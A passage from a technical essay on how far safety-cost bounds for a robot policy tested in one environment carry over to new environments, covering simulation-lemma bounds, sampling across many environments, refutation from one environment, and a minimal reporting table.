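$$\bigl|J_C(\pi, z) - J_C(\pi, z_0)\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T-1)}{2}.$$

For $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 500. A robot with a mean cost of 10 on the tested floor could therefore average up to about 510 on the other floor. To guarantee a change of less than 5, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00001.

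That is a very strict requirement for a physical system. Suppose random disturbances add a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, to the robot's position along a line at each step. Then $\varepsilon$ stays within 0.00001 only if the robot's average position after a step differs between the two floors by no more than about 0.25 micrometres. In a simulator without randomness, any difference in the next position makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

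Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved the result. The simple sum counts probability that has already diverged as if it could diverge again. Without this double counting, the bound is

$$T - \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 368 in the example instead of 500. At $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ the two bounds are nearly identical, so the requirement for a change below 5 stays the same.

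They also show that no better bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ alone. Their example, translated into costs, has a safe state and a hazard that the robot can never leave. In one environment, the robot stays in the safe state and its cost is 0. In the other, it slips into the hazard with probability 0.001 at each step, and its expected cost over 1,000 steps is 368.

Defenders of the closeness argument can answer that most mistakes aren't permanent. A robot that slips into a hazard can usually drive out again. Let $\kappa$ be the largest difference that the robot's current state can make to its expected future cost in the tested environment. Each of the $T-1$ transitions then changes the expected cost by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$, which gives

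$$\bigl|J_C(\pi, z) - J_C(\pi, z_0)\bigr| \;\le\; (T-1)\,\varepsilon\,\kappa.$$

If $\kappa = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the cost changes by at most 20 instead of 500, and guaranteeing a change below 5 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00025. *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (2024) proves a bound of this type for stock-ordering policies, with a constant that depends on the policy in place of the number of remaining steps.

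A tester can estimate $\kappa$ in the tested environment, but only by starting episodes from many states, including ones the policy rarely reaches there. This version helps very little if the policy can get stuck in a hazard for the rest of an episode, because $\kappa$ is then close to 1,000.

The requirement is also easier to meet if $\varepsilon$ is an average over the states that the policy visits, as in the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). Two floors can then differ completely in a corner that the robot never enters.

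A limit on the share of unsafe episodes transfers more easily to a new environment than a limit on mean cost. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of leaving the safe region changes by at most the sum of the per-step differences between the environments, or about $T\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps with a difference of $\varepsilon$ at each. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the bound is one percentage point.

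Establishing closeness from data alone is rarely worthwhile. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has at most a 0.00001 chance of slipping per step on a new floor, a tester would need about 300,000 steps there without a slip, or 300 full episodes. With that many episodes, the tester might as well measure the cost directly. Closeness is more useful when $\varepsilon$ comes from engineering knowledge, such as manufacturing tolerances for robots of the same model or, in the drone bound of Rabiei and colleagues, the accuracy of the low-level controller.

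### Tests that contain many environments

Some tests that seem to use a single environment use many, so the first premise doesn't describe them. The clearest case is the goal tasks of Ray and colleagues, which have a new layout every episode. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode, so their 10,000 episodes on a goal task are 10,000 draws from a distribution of layouts and can support a claim about new layouts from that distribution.

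The evidence for this objection is in the simulator's code. The tester should list what the simulator redraws at each reset and check that successive layouts differ. A task can be a distribution of environments in one respect and a single environment in another. For example, a goal task that moves the hazards may provide thousands of layouts but only one value of friction. In a separate test of the car policies, GS and colleagues also redrew the physical parameters for every episode, at several levels of randomisation, so those results cover a range of physics too.

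One long episode can also pass through many situations. A delivery robot that works in a city for a month meets thousands of kerbs, crossings and pedestrians. If the mix of situations stays stable and earlier events soon stop affecting later ones, the robot's average cost over the month approaches its long-run average in that city. A tester could then treat separate stretches of the journey as a sample.

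To justify this, the tester has to show that the stretches are close to independent, or correct for their correlation. If the correlation between the costs of stretches falls off geometrically, starting at $\rho$ for neighbouring stretches, then $n$ stretches give about as precise an average as

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, a thousand stretches are worth about 53. The tester also has to compare the mix of situations with the mix expected in deployment.

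Anything that stays constant for the whole episode still counts as a single draw. A month of deliveries by one robot covers many streets but only one city, one set of tyres and one season. Those deliveries could support a claim about other streets in that city, but not about other cities without further assumptions.

### What one environment can refute

A single environment can be enough to show that a policy fails, because one counterexample disproves the claim that the policy meets its cost limit in every environment in a set. Confirming a counterexample can take few episodes. For example, if a policy's costs on one floor have a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 25 and a maximum possible value of 1,000, about 280 episodes are enough to put the empirical Bernstein lower bound on the mean cost above a limit of 25 at 95% confidence.

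How the tester selected the environment matters for claims about the share of environments that fail or the average cost across them. Suppose the tester drew it at random and ran enough episodes to know its mean cost. If at most 5% of environments fail, a randomly drawn one has at most a 5% chance of failing, so after a single failure the tester can reject the 5% claim at 95% confidence. A single pass shows only, at the same confidence, that at most 95% fail. Similarly, if the average cost over all environments is at most 25, Markov's inequality implies that at most 5% of them have a mean cost of 500 or more, so the tester can reject that claim at the same confidence after drawing one such environment.

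A single bad environment found by a search doesn't refute either claim, because it could be the only bad one. But it can refute the claim about the average if the tester also knows how common that environment is in deployment. For example, an environment with a mean cost of 900 that makes up 3% of deployment adds 27 to the average, which is already above the limit of 25.

A team with one environment can therefore use it to reject bad policies before setting up more environments. Policies that pass still need the full test.

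### The shortest report that supports a claim about new environments

A claim about new environments needs at least six pieces of information. The example is a test of a frozen robot policy with a cost limit of 25.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Floors from a named version of a generator, with 6 to 12 hazards and friction between 0.4 and 1.0 |
| Number of environments | 2,400, drawn independently |
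| Unit of sampling | One floor, with one 1,000-step episode on each |
| Claim tested | Mean episode cost, averaged over the distribution, is at most 25 |
| Bound | Measured mean 14.1, standard deviation 25, maximum possible cost 1,000; empirical Bernstein upper bound 19.1 at 95% confidence |
| Selection rules | Policy chosen on other floors; sample size fixed in advance; one test; no floors excluded |

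The distribution has to include everything that varied. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* lists what can vary for robot arms, including the objects, tasks, lighting, table texture and starting positions. If any of these stayed fixed, the report should list it as fixed, because the bound doesn't cover changes in it.

Naming the unit of sampling prevents readers from mistaking episodes for environments. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of memory in robot policies, does this well. It treats each run as an independent trial and explains that its plots show uncertainty from the number of runs, not variation between tasks. Readers can then tell that a narrow range on one task doesn't imply similar results on another.

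The claim and the bound should also distinguish the confidence level from the tolerated failure rate, as GS and colleagues do. The confidence level describes the uncertainty from a limited sample, while the buyer chooses the tolerated failure rate according to how much risk is acceptable. A statement that a policy is "95% safe" could refer to either.

The selection rules let a reader judge whether the bound needs a correction. If the team tested ten policies on the same 2,400 floors and reported the best, a Bonferroni correction would raise the example's upper bound from 19.1 to about 22, assuming the same mean and spread. The policy would still pass, but a reader would need to know that ten policies were tested to check this.

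A team that tested on only one floor can fill in the same table. The number of environments is then 1, the unit of sampling is an episode, and the claim is that the policy's mean cost on that floor is at most 25.
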